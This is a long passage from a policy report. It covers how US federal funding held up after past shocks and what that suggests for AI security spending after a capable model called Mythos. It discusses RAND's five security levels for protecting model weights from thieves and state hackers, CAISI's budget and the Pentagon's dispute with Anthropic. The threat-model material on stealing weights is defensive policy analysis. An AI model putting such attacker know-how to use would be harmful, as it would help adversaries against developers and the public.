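The second surge was Apollo. President Kennedy proposed the moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space and five weeks after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. NASA's spending then rose eightfold, to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4 percent of all federal spending. Because of Sputnik, Kennedy already had an agency that could take on the job, but the sums people now associate with Sputnik required another shock and a president who wanted to spend.

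NASA's budget was already falling when astronauts first landed on the Moon. In fiscal year 1969, which ended three weeks before the landing, the agency spent $4.3 billion, 28 percent less than in 1966 and more than a third less after inflation. Contractors had built most of the hardware by then, and the government also needed money for the Vietnam War. Even so, NASA remained many times larger than its predecessor.

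### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Within months, on 10 January 2002, President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. Federal spending on preventing and defending against biological weapons rose from $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2001 to $5.0 billion in 2002 and $7.2 billion in 2004, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

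Most of the increase in US biodefense funding after the 2001 anthrax letters lasted. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) reports civilian funding of $5.8 billion in 2006 and $5.7 billion in 2011. Prices rose by about 12 percent over those five years, so the budget shrank slowly in real terms, but it remained several times larger than before the letters. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes support from both Bush and Obama and from both parties in Congress. The funding lasted without a second major attack, so a single AI shock might also lead to lasting investment.

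Most of the money, however, went to programmes that had other uses. Sell and Watson put 88 percent of the proposed 2014 budget in this group, which includes research on infectious diseases at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Programmes that dealt only with biological attacks received $671 million in 2006 and $558 million in 2011. The total therefore overstates how steady funding against bioterrorism was, and Congress might have funded some of the research anyway. But programmes with other uses have supporters even in years without attacks.

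Funding for state and local preparedness held up much worse. The administration's 2014 request was $658 million, 30 percent below the 2002 level even before adjusting for inflation. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes a brief surge in which many public health laboratories used the first money to buy equipment, hire staff and arrange round-the-clock cover.

A new threat can get lasting money partly at the expense of an old one. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, apparently because terrorism had become the priority. Total preparedness spending roughly doubled when they included grants to fire departments, most of which concerned terrorism.

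Congress tried to protect one part of biodefence by funding it ten years ahead. Drug companies saw little reason to develop anthrax or smallpox treatments they might never sell. Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, lets the government promise to buy a set quantity of a treatment at a set price up to ten years before it is ready. The developer can collect up to half of the contract's value for reaching milestones. Congress provided $5.593 billion at the start to cover 2004 to 2013.

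A later Congress can still change an appropriation of this kind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, lawmakers cancelled or moved $2.291 billion, 41 percent of the total:

| Where the BioShield money went | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Purchases of treatments | about $3.3 billion |
| Development of treatments at an earlier stage | $1,825 million |
| Basic research on biodefence and infectious disease | $304 million |
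| Pandemic influenza | $137 million |
| Cancelled outright | $25 million |

Four-fifths of the money Congress took from purchases went to an office that helps companies develop the same kinds of treatments. Companies can need that help before a government promise to buy is of much use. BioShield's first contract, $879 million for a new anthrax vaccine, had collapsed in 2006 when the company missed a milestone. The advance therefore kept nearly all of the money in the field for ten years, though not in the programme Congress had designed.

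Congress provided $255 million for 2014, the first year after the advance ran out. This was less than the average of $330 million a year that the government had committed to purchases over the previous ten years. The law authorised up to $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018, an average of $560 million a year.

### Ebola and COVID-19

Public health is the clearest case of funding falling back after a shock. In *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020) found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had less money for prevention and emergency preparedness in 2020 than in 2011. The Hospital Preparedness Program, the only federal source of money for preparing the health system for emergencies, shrank from 2003 to 2018. The 2014 Ebola epidemic, which fell within both periods, did not reverse either decline.

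Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola in December 2014. Most of it was for the response, and none of it was a permanent increase in funding. When the Zika virus spread in 2016, the White House moved about $500 million of unspent Ebola money to Zika while Congress argued for months over a new request.

The CDC's grants for state and local preparedness did not keep up with inflation, even after COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. They were worth about $660 million in 2013, before either epidemic, $675 million in 2019 and $735 million in 2024. Prices rose by about 35 percent between 2013 and 2024, so the grants bought roughly a sixth less in 2024 than in 2013. In 2022 the Biden administration asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it.

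Preparedness money began to decline long before COVID-19, which may be an unusual case because arguments about lockdowns and vaccines made public health a partisan issue. Research funding held up better, as it had after the anthrax letters. Sen-Crowe and colleagues found that NIH funding for prevention grew overall between 2008 and 2019, while the budgets for hospitals and health departments shrank.

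### SolarWinds and the Technology Modernization Fund

The SolarWinds hack is the closest of these shocks to Mythos. In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software and used it to get into several federal agencies. A month later, President-elect Biden cited the breaches when he proposed $9 billion for the Technology Modernization Fund in a pandemic relief package, according to GovCIO Media's *TMF, Cybersecurity Get Support in Biden’s Proposed Stimulus Package*.

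The Hill's *Senate includes nearly $2 billion in cyber, tech funds to COVID-19 bill* reported that the House removed the fund's money and the Senate put back $1 billion of it. Biden signed the bill in March 2021. Approving the money took only three months because it was part of a huge COVID-19 bill that was already moving through Congress.

Officials called the relief bill's cyber money a "down payment", according to The Hill's *House approves cyber funds in relief package as officials press for more*, but the Technology Modernization Fund received little more. Biden's next budget asked for another $500 million for the fund, according to The Hill's *Biden budget request calls for major investments in cybersecurity, emerging technologies*. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) lists no appropriation for 2022, and by 2024 Congress was taking money back.

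The fund's legal authority to start projects expired on 12 December 2025, after a 43-day government shutdown had crowded out other business. This froze nearly $200 million already in the fund, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. Lawmakers extended the authority to September 2026 and then, in a stopgap, only to 11 December. For 2027 the White House sought no new money and instead proposed letting agencies transfer up to $100 million a year of unused funds, MeriTalk reported.

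The fund had several weaknesses unrelated to the threat from hackers. Congress had meant agencies to replenish it by repaying its investments out of their savings. By June 2025 the projects had saved $13.5 million of an expected $1.06 billion, with nearly all of the rest expected in 2027 or later. GAO does not consider that a failure, since new computer systems take years to produce savings, but appropriators had to decide on the fund's budget before the projects had saved much. More than half of the projects were expected to bring other benefits, such as better security, but no savings.

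The surge still paid for some AI safety work, which its sponsors are unlikely to have had in mind. GAO's list of projects includes $10 million in July 2024 for "Improving AI Safety for a Smarter Future" at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. CAISI now receives the same amount each year.

CISA also received $650 million from the 2021 law. Unlike the fund, it had a substantial regular budget, which Congress raised from about $2.0 billion in 2021 to $2.9 billion in 2023. The alarm had thus led to more annual funding for CISA, though the increase may not last.

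### What the lasting programmes had in common

| Budget line | Before the shock | High point | Five years after | Ten years after | Above the old level after inflation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA and its predecessor | $89 million (1958) | $5.9 billion (1966) | $2.6 billion (1963) | $4.7 billion (1968) | Yes |
| National Science Foundation | $40 million (1957) | nearly $500 million (1968) | about $320 million (1963) | nearly $500 million (1968) | Yes |
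| Biodefence, without BioShield | $1.3 billion (2001) | at least $6.3 billion (2004) | $5.8 billion (2006) | $5.7 billion (2011) | Yes |
| State and local health preparedness, after Ebola | about $660 million (2013) | $735 million (2024) | $675 million (2019) | $735 million (2024) | No |
| Technology Modernization Fund | $25 million (2020) | $1.025 billion (2021) | $5 million (2026) | Due in 2031 | No |

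The first two biodefence figures come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and the last two from Sell and Watson. The two sources cover different programmes, so the drop between 2004 and 2006 may not be real, but the difference from 2001 is far too large to be due to the change of source.

Funding seems to last longer when a permanent agency manages it. NASA, the National Science Foundation and the NIH each had staff who prepared a request every year and could defend it in Congress. The Technology Modernization Fund had a small office, a board and an expiry date. But the CDC is also a permanent agency, and its preparedness grants lost value, so permanence can't be the whole explanation.

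A standing rival matters less to sustained funding than the Sputnik story suggests. The Soviet Union helped NASA by producing a second shock in 1961. But biodefence kept most of its money without a comparable rival or a second attack, and the fund shrank after SolarWinds even though Russian hackers remained active. A rival probably helps most when it keeps doing things the public can see.

The evidence that contractors and local beneficiaries help funding last is also mixed. At its peak Apollo employed about 400,000 people, mostly at companies and universities across the country, but Congress still cut NASA's budget before the landing. Every state receives health preparedness grants, which should have won the grants supporters in every congressional delegation. The Technology Modernization Fund had support from both parties and from industry groups, but its direct customers were federal IT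 departments, which have no voting constituency.

Budgets were most likely to last when they paid for something people used in ordinary years. Scientists publish infectious disease research whether or not there is an attack, and students kept borrowing under the education act long after worry about Sputnik had faded. A health department's emergency staff, by contrast, are most valuable in an emergency that may never come. This pattern suggests that an AI testing body that helps agencies decide which models to buy is more likely to keep its funding than a team kept ready for an AI-enabled attack, even if the team would prevent more harm. The pattern comes from a handful of famous cases, all of which led to new funding, so it is not evidence about shocks that Congress ignored.

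After the same shock, some funding can last while other funding fades. After the anthrax letters, research funding leveled off at a higher level, while grants to health departments shrank. After SolarWinds, CISA's regular budget grew, while the fund fell below where it had started. Whether a jump in AI capability leads to lasting investment may therefore depend more on which account Congress puts the first money into than on how frightening the jump is.

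Governments also tend to divert one-time money to the next emergency. Congress moved BioShield money to pandemic influenza in 2009, and the White House moved Ebola money to Zika. AI safety has already received money this way, from the fund that grew after SolarWinds. If Congress responds to Mythos with a large one-time sum, any money the agencies haven't spent by the next emergency will be easy to redirect.

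## Why commercial AI differs from earlier defence mobilisations

After Sputnik and the anthrax letters, the federal government mainly paid for things that had few other buyers, such as moon rockets and anthrax vaccine. AI models have many other buyers, and companies build them with private money. A government alarmed by a jump in AI capability therefore does not need to fund the technology, but it does have to decide how much to spend on making these companies' models safer, and the companies may not want its help.

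People who want a larger federal role usually compare AI with the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Early semiconductors are a closer match because they also became a mass-market product. The table compares all three with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Semiconductors from the 1960s | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
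| Who pays | The government | The government | Companies, helped by military orders | Investors and customers |
| Who owns the result | The government | The government | Companies | Companies |
| Who has the expertise | Scientists and contractors under army direction | NASA and its contractors | Companies | A few companies |
| Who the customers are | The military | NASA | First the military and NASA, then everyone | Businesses and the public, with the government a small buyer |
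| Can the state keep it secret? | For about four years | Only partly, but few countries could afford a copy | No, though export controls slow rivals down | Only briefly |

### Who pays and who has the expertise

Companies now spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion at the time, or about $30 billion to $50 billion today, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Apollo cost about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, or roughly $260 billion to $320 billion today, depending on the price index. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on AI data centres. That is more than Apollo's total cost in today's money.

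The shift from government to company funding of research took decades and extends well beyond AI. In 1964 the federal government paid for 67 percent of all research and development in the United States, according to the National Science Foundation. Its share fell below half around 1980 and was about 18 percent in 2022, mainly because company research grew much faster.

The gap between private and federal funding is even wider in AI. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, compared with more than $109 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024. In 2021, a national commission on AI recommended $16 billion of federal research funding for 2025, about five times what the government spent. Federal agencies paid for much of the early work, including the first AI programs in the 1950s, but this gave them no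 ownership of the products companies later built on it.

The gap is widest for testing. CAISI's $10 million and the £66 million of Britain's AI Security Institute come to roughly $100 million a year, so

private investment / public testing budgets ≈ $109 billion / $0.1 billion ≈ 1,100.

This ratio is a poor guide to how much testing is needed. A public laboratory doesn't have to double in size whenever a company doubles its data centres, and companies also test their own models. The ratio matters more for hiring, because public laboratories and companies want the same engineers.

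Private firms did much of the work on the earlier projects. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* (2002) lists the chemical company DuPont among the builders of the project's plants, and DuPont agreed to a fee of one dollar for its largest job, the plutonium works at Hanford. But the government decided what its contractors built, and it owned the finished work. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye points out that officials planned and coordinated these projects closely and seldom used off-the-shelf parts. AI researchers, by contrast, have mostly gone to a handful of companies, and nearly all the leading teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Officials have to ask a company how it trained its model.

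### What the Pentagon lost when chips went commercial

In 1962 the American military and space programmes bought every integrated circuit that US companies produced, according to the economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). Many went into the guidance computers of Minuteman missiles and Apollo spacecraft. Large orders helped companies learn to make chips cheaply, and the average price fell from $50 to $2.33 by 1968. Commercial computer makers then started buying, and the government's share of the market dropped to 37 percent. The government's purchases grew from $4 million to about $115 million over those six years, but it lost influence because other customers' purchases grew faster.

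When the Pentagon was the main customer for chips, it could decide which ones companies developed and how reliable they had to be. Today it accounts for only one or two percent of sales, so it has to take what the commercial market produces or pay a lot for something different. In the 1980s it spent about $1 billion on a programme to develop fast military chips, but commercial chips kept improving at least as quickly. In 1987 it agreed to pay about half the cost of Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers, because officials feared depending on Japanese suppliers.

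The Pentagon also lost the power to keep a supplier in business. From 2004 it paid IBM to make its most sensitive chips in a secure American factory. But IBM's chip business was losing money, and in 2015 IBM handed its factories to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. Officials could review the deal, but they couldn't make IBM keep producing chips. To get more chips made in the United States, Congress had to offer companies $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies in a 2022 law. In the 1960s, the government had gained much of its influence over the industry just by buying things it needed anyway.

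Frontier AI companies depended about as little on the military at the start as chipmakers did after thirty years. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) compares the Pentagon's two-year award to Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, with the company's annualised revenue, which passed $47 billion in May 2026. The award therefore came to at most about 0.2 percent of revenue a year. A customer that small can't get a company to rebuild its security by threatening to buy elsewhere, so the government would have to pay for the extra protection or require it by law.

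### Why companies underspend on protection

A company that loses its model to a thief, or whose model helps a criminal, bears only part of the harm. Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of damage, of which $1 billion would fall on the company as lost business. Suppose also that a security programme costing $50 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. The expected savings each year are

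for the company: 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million

for everyone, including the company: 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million.

The programme would save the public four times its cost, but a company that cared only about its own losses wouldn't buy it. These numbers are invented, but such a company would make the same choice whenever a safeguard cost more than it saved the company and less than it saved everyone. The July break-in is a real example, since OpenAI ran the test and Hugging Face bore the harm.

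CSIS similarly argues that companies underinvest in research that mostly benefits others, such as work on cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

An AI company's weights are its most valuable property, so it has a strong reason to protect them from thieves who would sell a competing service. It has much less reason to protect them from a foreign intelligence agency that would use a stolen model in secret, because the company might not lose a single customer. Strict security also slows down researchers, which is a serious drawback when a competitor is a few weeks behind. Companies don't publish what they spend on protecting weights, so outsiders can't measure the shortfall directly. The best available evidence is a comparison between the attackers companies prepare for and the attackers they might face.

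In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. Each describes the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
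| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget at the highest level is a million times the budget at the lowest. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack that a developer has to stop.

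AI companies have mostly aimed for the middle of this scale. Anthropic designed the security measures it added in May 2025 against criminals and most other attackers, but not against states that specifically target the company. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops, but expected companies to move them all into data centres. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would take years and help from the national security agencies.

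Some of that work has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of the requirements for a data centre at Security Level 5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

The case for public money is good at the top two security levels, because few commercial customers would pay extra to keep a model from a foreign spy agency, and governments know things about such agencies' methods that companies don't. The case is much weaker at SL2 and SL3, because companies already have commercial reasons to stop ordinary criminals, and a subsidy would partly replace what they would spend anyway.

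### How long a secret lasts

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Its spies had stolen the design, but it still had to build factories to produce the nuclear material. Enriched uranium accounted for 63 percent of the Manhattan Project's costs and plutonium production for another 21 percent, according to NTI. Someone who steals an AI model's weights skips the equivalent stage, because the weights are the product of the expensive training. The thief needs only enough chips to run the model.

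Rivals can also catch up without stealing weights. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first showed that type of reasoning model, and GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos within weeks. This is partly because the techniques behind AI progress are hard to contain. A company can keep its weights in one guarded place, but techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and engineers take some of them along when they change jobs. A later report from RAND applies the idea of five security levels to these techniques.

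If a rival would build an equally capable model in six months anyway, perfect protection for the weights gains at most six months. That delay can still matter a lot. A theft of Mythos in its first week, for example, would have deprived the selected companies of their head start on fixing flaws. But a delay is useful only if somebody uses it to repair software, so money for protecting weights does more good when there is also money for defending hospitals and water companies. Money for defence helps whichever model the attacker uses, even after a model of this kind is free to download and protecting weights no longer helps.

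### A supplier the Pentagon was fighting

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the events that followed.

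On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the company's restrictions, and made two threats. The Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or it could use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to force it to comply. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

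Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that relied on them. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memorandum justified the designation, emailed Anthropic about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

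Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks later. By 16 April the White House was discussing how to use the model across the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Axios noted that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos while the department's lawyers argued that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, adds that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

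The dispute also hindered the response to Mythos. Several people declined to discuss the model with Axios because of the lawsuit, during the same weeks that officials were supposed to be helping utilities prepare for Mythos.

The government had used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation made under a 2010 defence law, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do that, and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as requiring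 no bad intent, so it was enough that Claude might refuse a task during an operation.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the government.

The Pentagon's best argument, as put by AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, is that a company can't embed itself in military systems and also keep a private veto over lawful operations. Elected leaders are accountable for a war in a way that a supplier isn't. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It is a weaker reason to order every defence contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic, as Hegseth also did.

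Seventeen former national security officials have supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that developers will hesitate to add safeguards if they could be blacklisted for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes. If the officials are right, the dispute could reduce the security work that companies fund themselves, which is probably most of the total.

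By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies other than Anthropic, including xAI and Google, to use AI on classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government therefore depended on Anthropic most in the few weeks before GPT-5.5 came out, when it needed to understand the new threat, but its dependence on the small group of companies that can build such models has no obvious end.

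Losing the Pentagon's business hardly hurt Anthropic. The greater danger was losing other customers too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the company's evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But its revenue grew rapidly, and it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

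The government acted faster through legal powers than through contracts. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers until the department lifted the order on 30 June. Such an order is tempting after a scare because it costs the government almost nothing. But deciding which models justify one takes skilled testers, and the order provides no money for them.

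### Proposals for a state-led project

A government programme to build advanced AI could still depend on companies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area. It asked Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. Companies would have done much of the work, as they did in the original Manhattan Project in the 1940s.

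Laye prefers the model of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme that helped companies develop COVID-19 vaccines. In Laye's version, the government would set goals and tests, fund some ambitious research, coordinate computing power and protect companies from foreign spies. Laye was certain that within a year this would produce AI that makes AI research ten times faster.

Operation Warp Speed is a poor precedent for building AI. The government committed billions of dollars to vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, which removed a risk that companies were reluctant to take. AI companies are already taking enormous risks with investors' money. The approach would suit SL5 security much better, because it has few commercial buyers and a government promise to pay for it could persuade companies to develop it.

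The best-known case against a state-led project is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They argue that such a project assumes rivals would do nothing while the United States gained a decisive advantage. In their view, China could see the huge facilities being built and would have strong reasons to sabotage them or start a race of its own. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter any country from trying to dominate, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a first strike. They recommend preparing for that stand-off, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and building more chips in the United States.

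A company close to an AI breakthrough should alarm Chinese leaders nearly as much as a government project would, so leaving AI to companies may not avoid the danger of provoking China. The argument that peace depends on each side being able to sabotage the other's most dangerous project also complicates the case for SL5. If that argument is right, defences that could defeat the best state hackers might make peace less stable, though ordinary protection against theft would not.

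AI companies have their own reasons to like talk of a national race. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, argues that such talk helps the industry win government support and makes regulation look like a threat to the national interest. That support would tend to raise public spending on AI, though not necessarily on AI security.

The most careful forecast, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), found a state-led project unlikely but far from impossible. Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy for three hours and asked them who would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming it appears in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government could decide when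 training started and stopped, and received the finished model to use as it liked.

The average forecast for a government-led project was 34 percent, divided as follows:

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalised company | 4% |
| Company under legal compulsion | 3% |

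The participants were very unsure. Their 90 percent ranges ran on average from 11 to 61 percent, and three hours of discussion barely changed their minds. The policy experts thought a government project was more likely than the forecasters did, at 40 percent against 28. A one-in-three chance doesn't support Laye's claim that the exercise confirmed a new Manhattan Project was not feasible.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave the participants a list of 35 American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects and 57 percent of the dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses), but only 23 percent of past advances in AI. Frontier AI belongs in all three groups, so a forecast based on this list depends heavily on which group seems most relevant. The participants also thought that the government might act too late, because AI that speeds up research would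 have few attention-grabbing features. They thought large appropriations would be hard to get, too.

*Soft Nationalization* describes a different route, in which the government gradually gains control of AI companies through many separate measures rather than taking over AI development in a single project. The events of 2026 look more like this. Within five months, officials threatened to compel one company to supply its model, blacklisted it, negotiated for its next model and used export controls to restrict the ones after that. None of these steps needed an appropriation. If this continues, the government could gain a good deal of control over AI companies while its own capacity to test their models stays about the same.

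## US civilian agencies: testing, standards and cyber defence

Outside the military and intelligence agencies, the main US agencies for AI security are CAISI, which tests models, and CISA, which helps federal agencies, companies and utilities defend their networks. Both were struggling when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. CAISI lost its new director that month, and CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. By early December, Congress still hadn't passed a 2027 budget for either.

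### What CAISI does

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its staff test new models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them, and give the companies feedback. They also test foreign models, and CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026. In theory, the office also coordinates other agencies' work on AI risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a small staff with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

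No law obliges a company or another agency to act on CAISI's findings, so a bigger budget would pay for more tests without making anyone use the results. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model only days before the Commerce Department's export order took it offline in June. Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between officials and business leaders with access to the president.

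Testing AI systems is also getting harder. Testers used to check only a system's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that this is no longer enough, because an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way. Testers now have to examine every step the agent took, and there is no standard process for doing that.

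### CAISI's money, year by year

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 figure is a maximum, however. Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

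CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Transformer says it is spreading over two years. The loan is presumably for the AI safety project that the fund approved in July 2024. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a transfer of $4.3 million in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. That is close to half the loan, although NIST describes it only as money for modernising computer systems.

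| Fiscal year | From Congress | From the loan | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2027, at the stopgap's yearly rate | Up to $10 million | None | Up to $10 million |
| 2027, as the White House requested | $27 million | None | $27 million |

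The stopgap continued CAISI's yearly appropriation but did not replace the loan. Unless CAISI had saved part of the loan, its budget fell by about a third on 1 October 2026, almost six months after the Mythos announcement.

By contrast, the White House's request, written before Mythos, would add $16 million to CAISI's budget and create 34 posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $11 million would pay for testing American and foreign systems for abilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, and to promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request was before Congress even when CAISI had no director to argue for it.

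(Two NIST officials put the total slightly higher. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, show CAISI growing from $11 million to $28 million, because they also count an inflation adjustment for NIST's AI work.)

AI was the only research field at NIST for which the White House sought an increase. Its proposal would raise NIST's AI funding from $56 million to $73 million, while cutting quantum technology by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. Funding for NIST's cybersecurity and privacy programme would fall from $88 million to $85 million. The administration evidently considered AI testing important even before Mythos.

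This makes it harder to attribute to Mythos any increase that Congress eventually passes. The House committee's bill gives NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, about half a percent less than the White House requested. If comparable spending ends up that close to the request, CAISI would have to get more than about $27 million before any of the increase could plausibly be attributed to the jump in AI capability. A budget of $20 million, twice the current one, would look like a response to Mythos even though it would be less than the earlier plan.

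### What the House and Senate committees did

Two weeks after the Mythos announcement, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee with 25 other signatories, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday. They asked for more money for NIST and CAISI but named no amount. They argued that NIST's work keeps the United States ahead in AI, which did not depend on Mythos, and they did not mention it.

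House appropriators had little room to expand CAISI. Their bill cuts NIST's laboratory programmes by 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, so a larger CAISI would mean a smaller budget for some other laboratory. The committee did find money elsewhere in NIST. The White House wanted to abolish the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advise small manufacturers, but the committee kept $175 million for it. The committee also put $275 million, about ten times what the White House wanted for CAISI, into research projects outside NIST's own laboratories, a category that Congress uses for projects its members request.

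The report that accompanies the bill shows how small CAISI's budget is, since in it the House Appropriations Committee (2026) sets aside up to $8 million for NIST to help train emergency crews to fly drones. The committee also directs NIST to write, within 180 days, a voluntary AI framework covering supply chains, testing and monitoring. It wants guidance on the security of open-source models and encourages NIST's work on standards for AI agents. The passages on open-source models and agents add tasks but no money. Their tone is also rather relaxed for early May 2026, since the committee describes the lack of standards for agents mainly as a barrier to adopting AI.

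Senate appropriators released their own, larger bill in November. It totals $81.1 billion for commerce, justice and science, compared with about $78 billion for 2026. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI, quantum science and weather research among the fields the Senate committee wants to support. CAISI can't spend any money that either committee sets aside for it until both chambers agree on a bill and the president signs it.

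### A bill that names a sum but provides no money

The most direct attempt to strengthen CAISI is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would establish the office in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June by 29 votes to 0.

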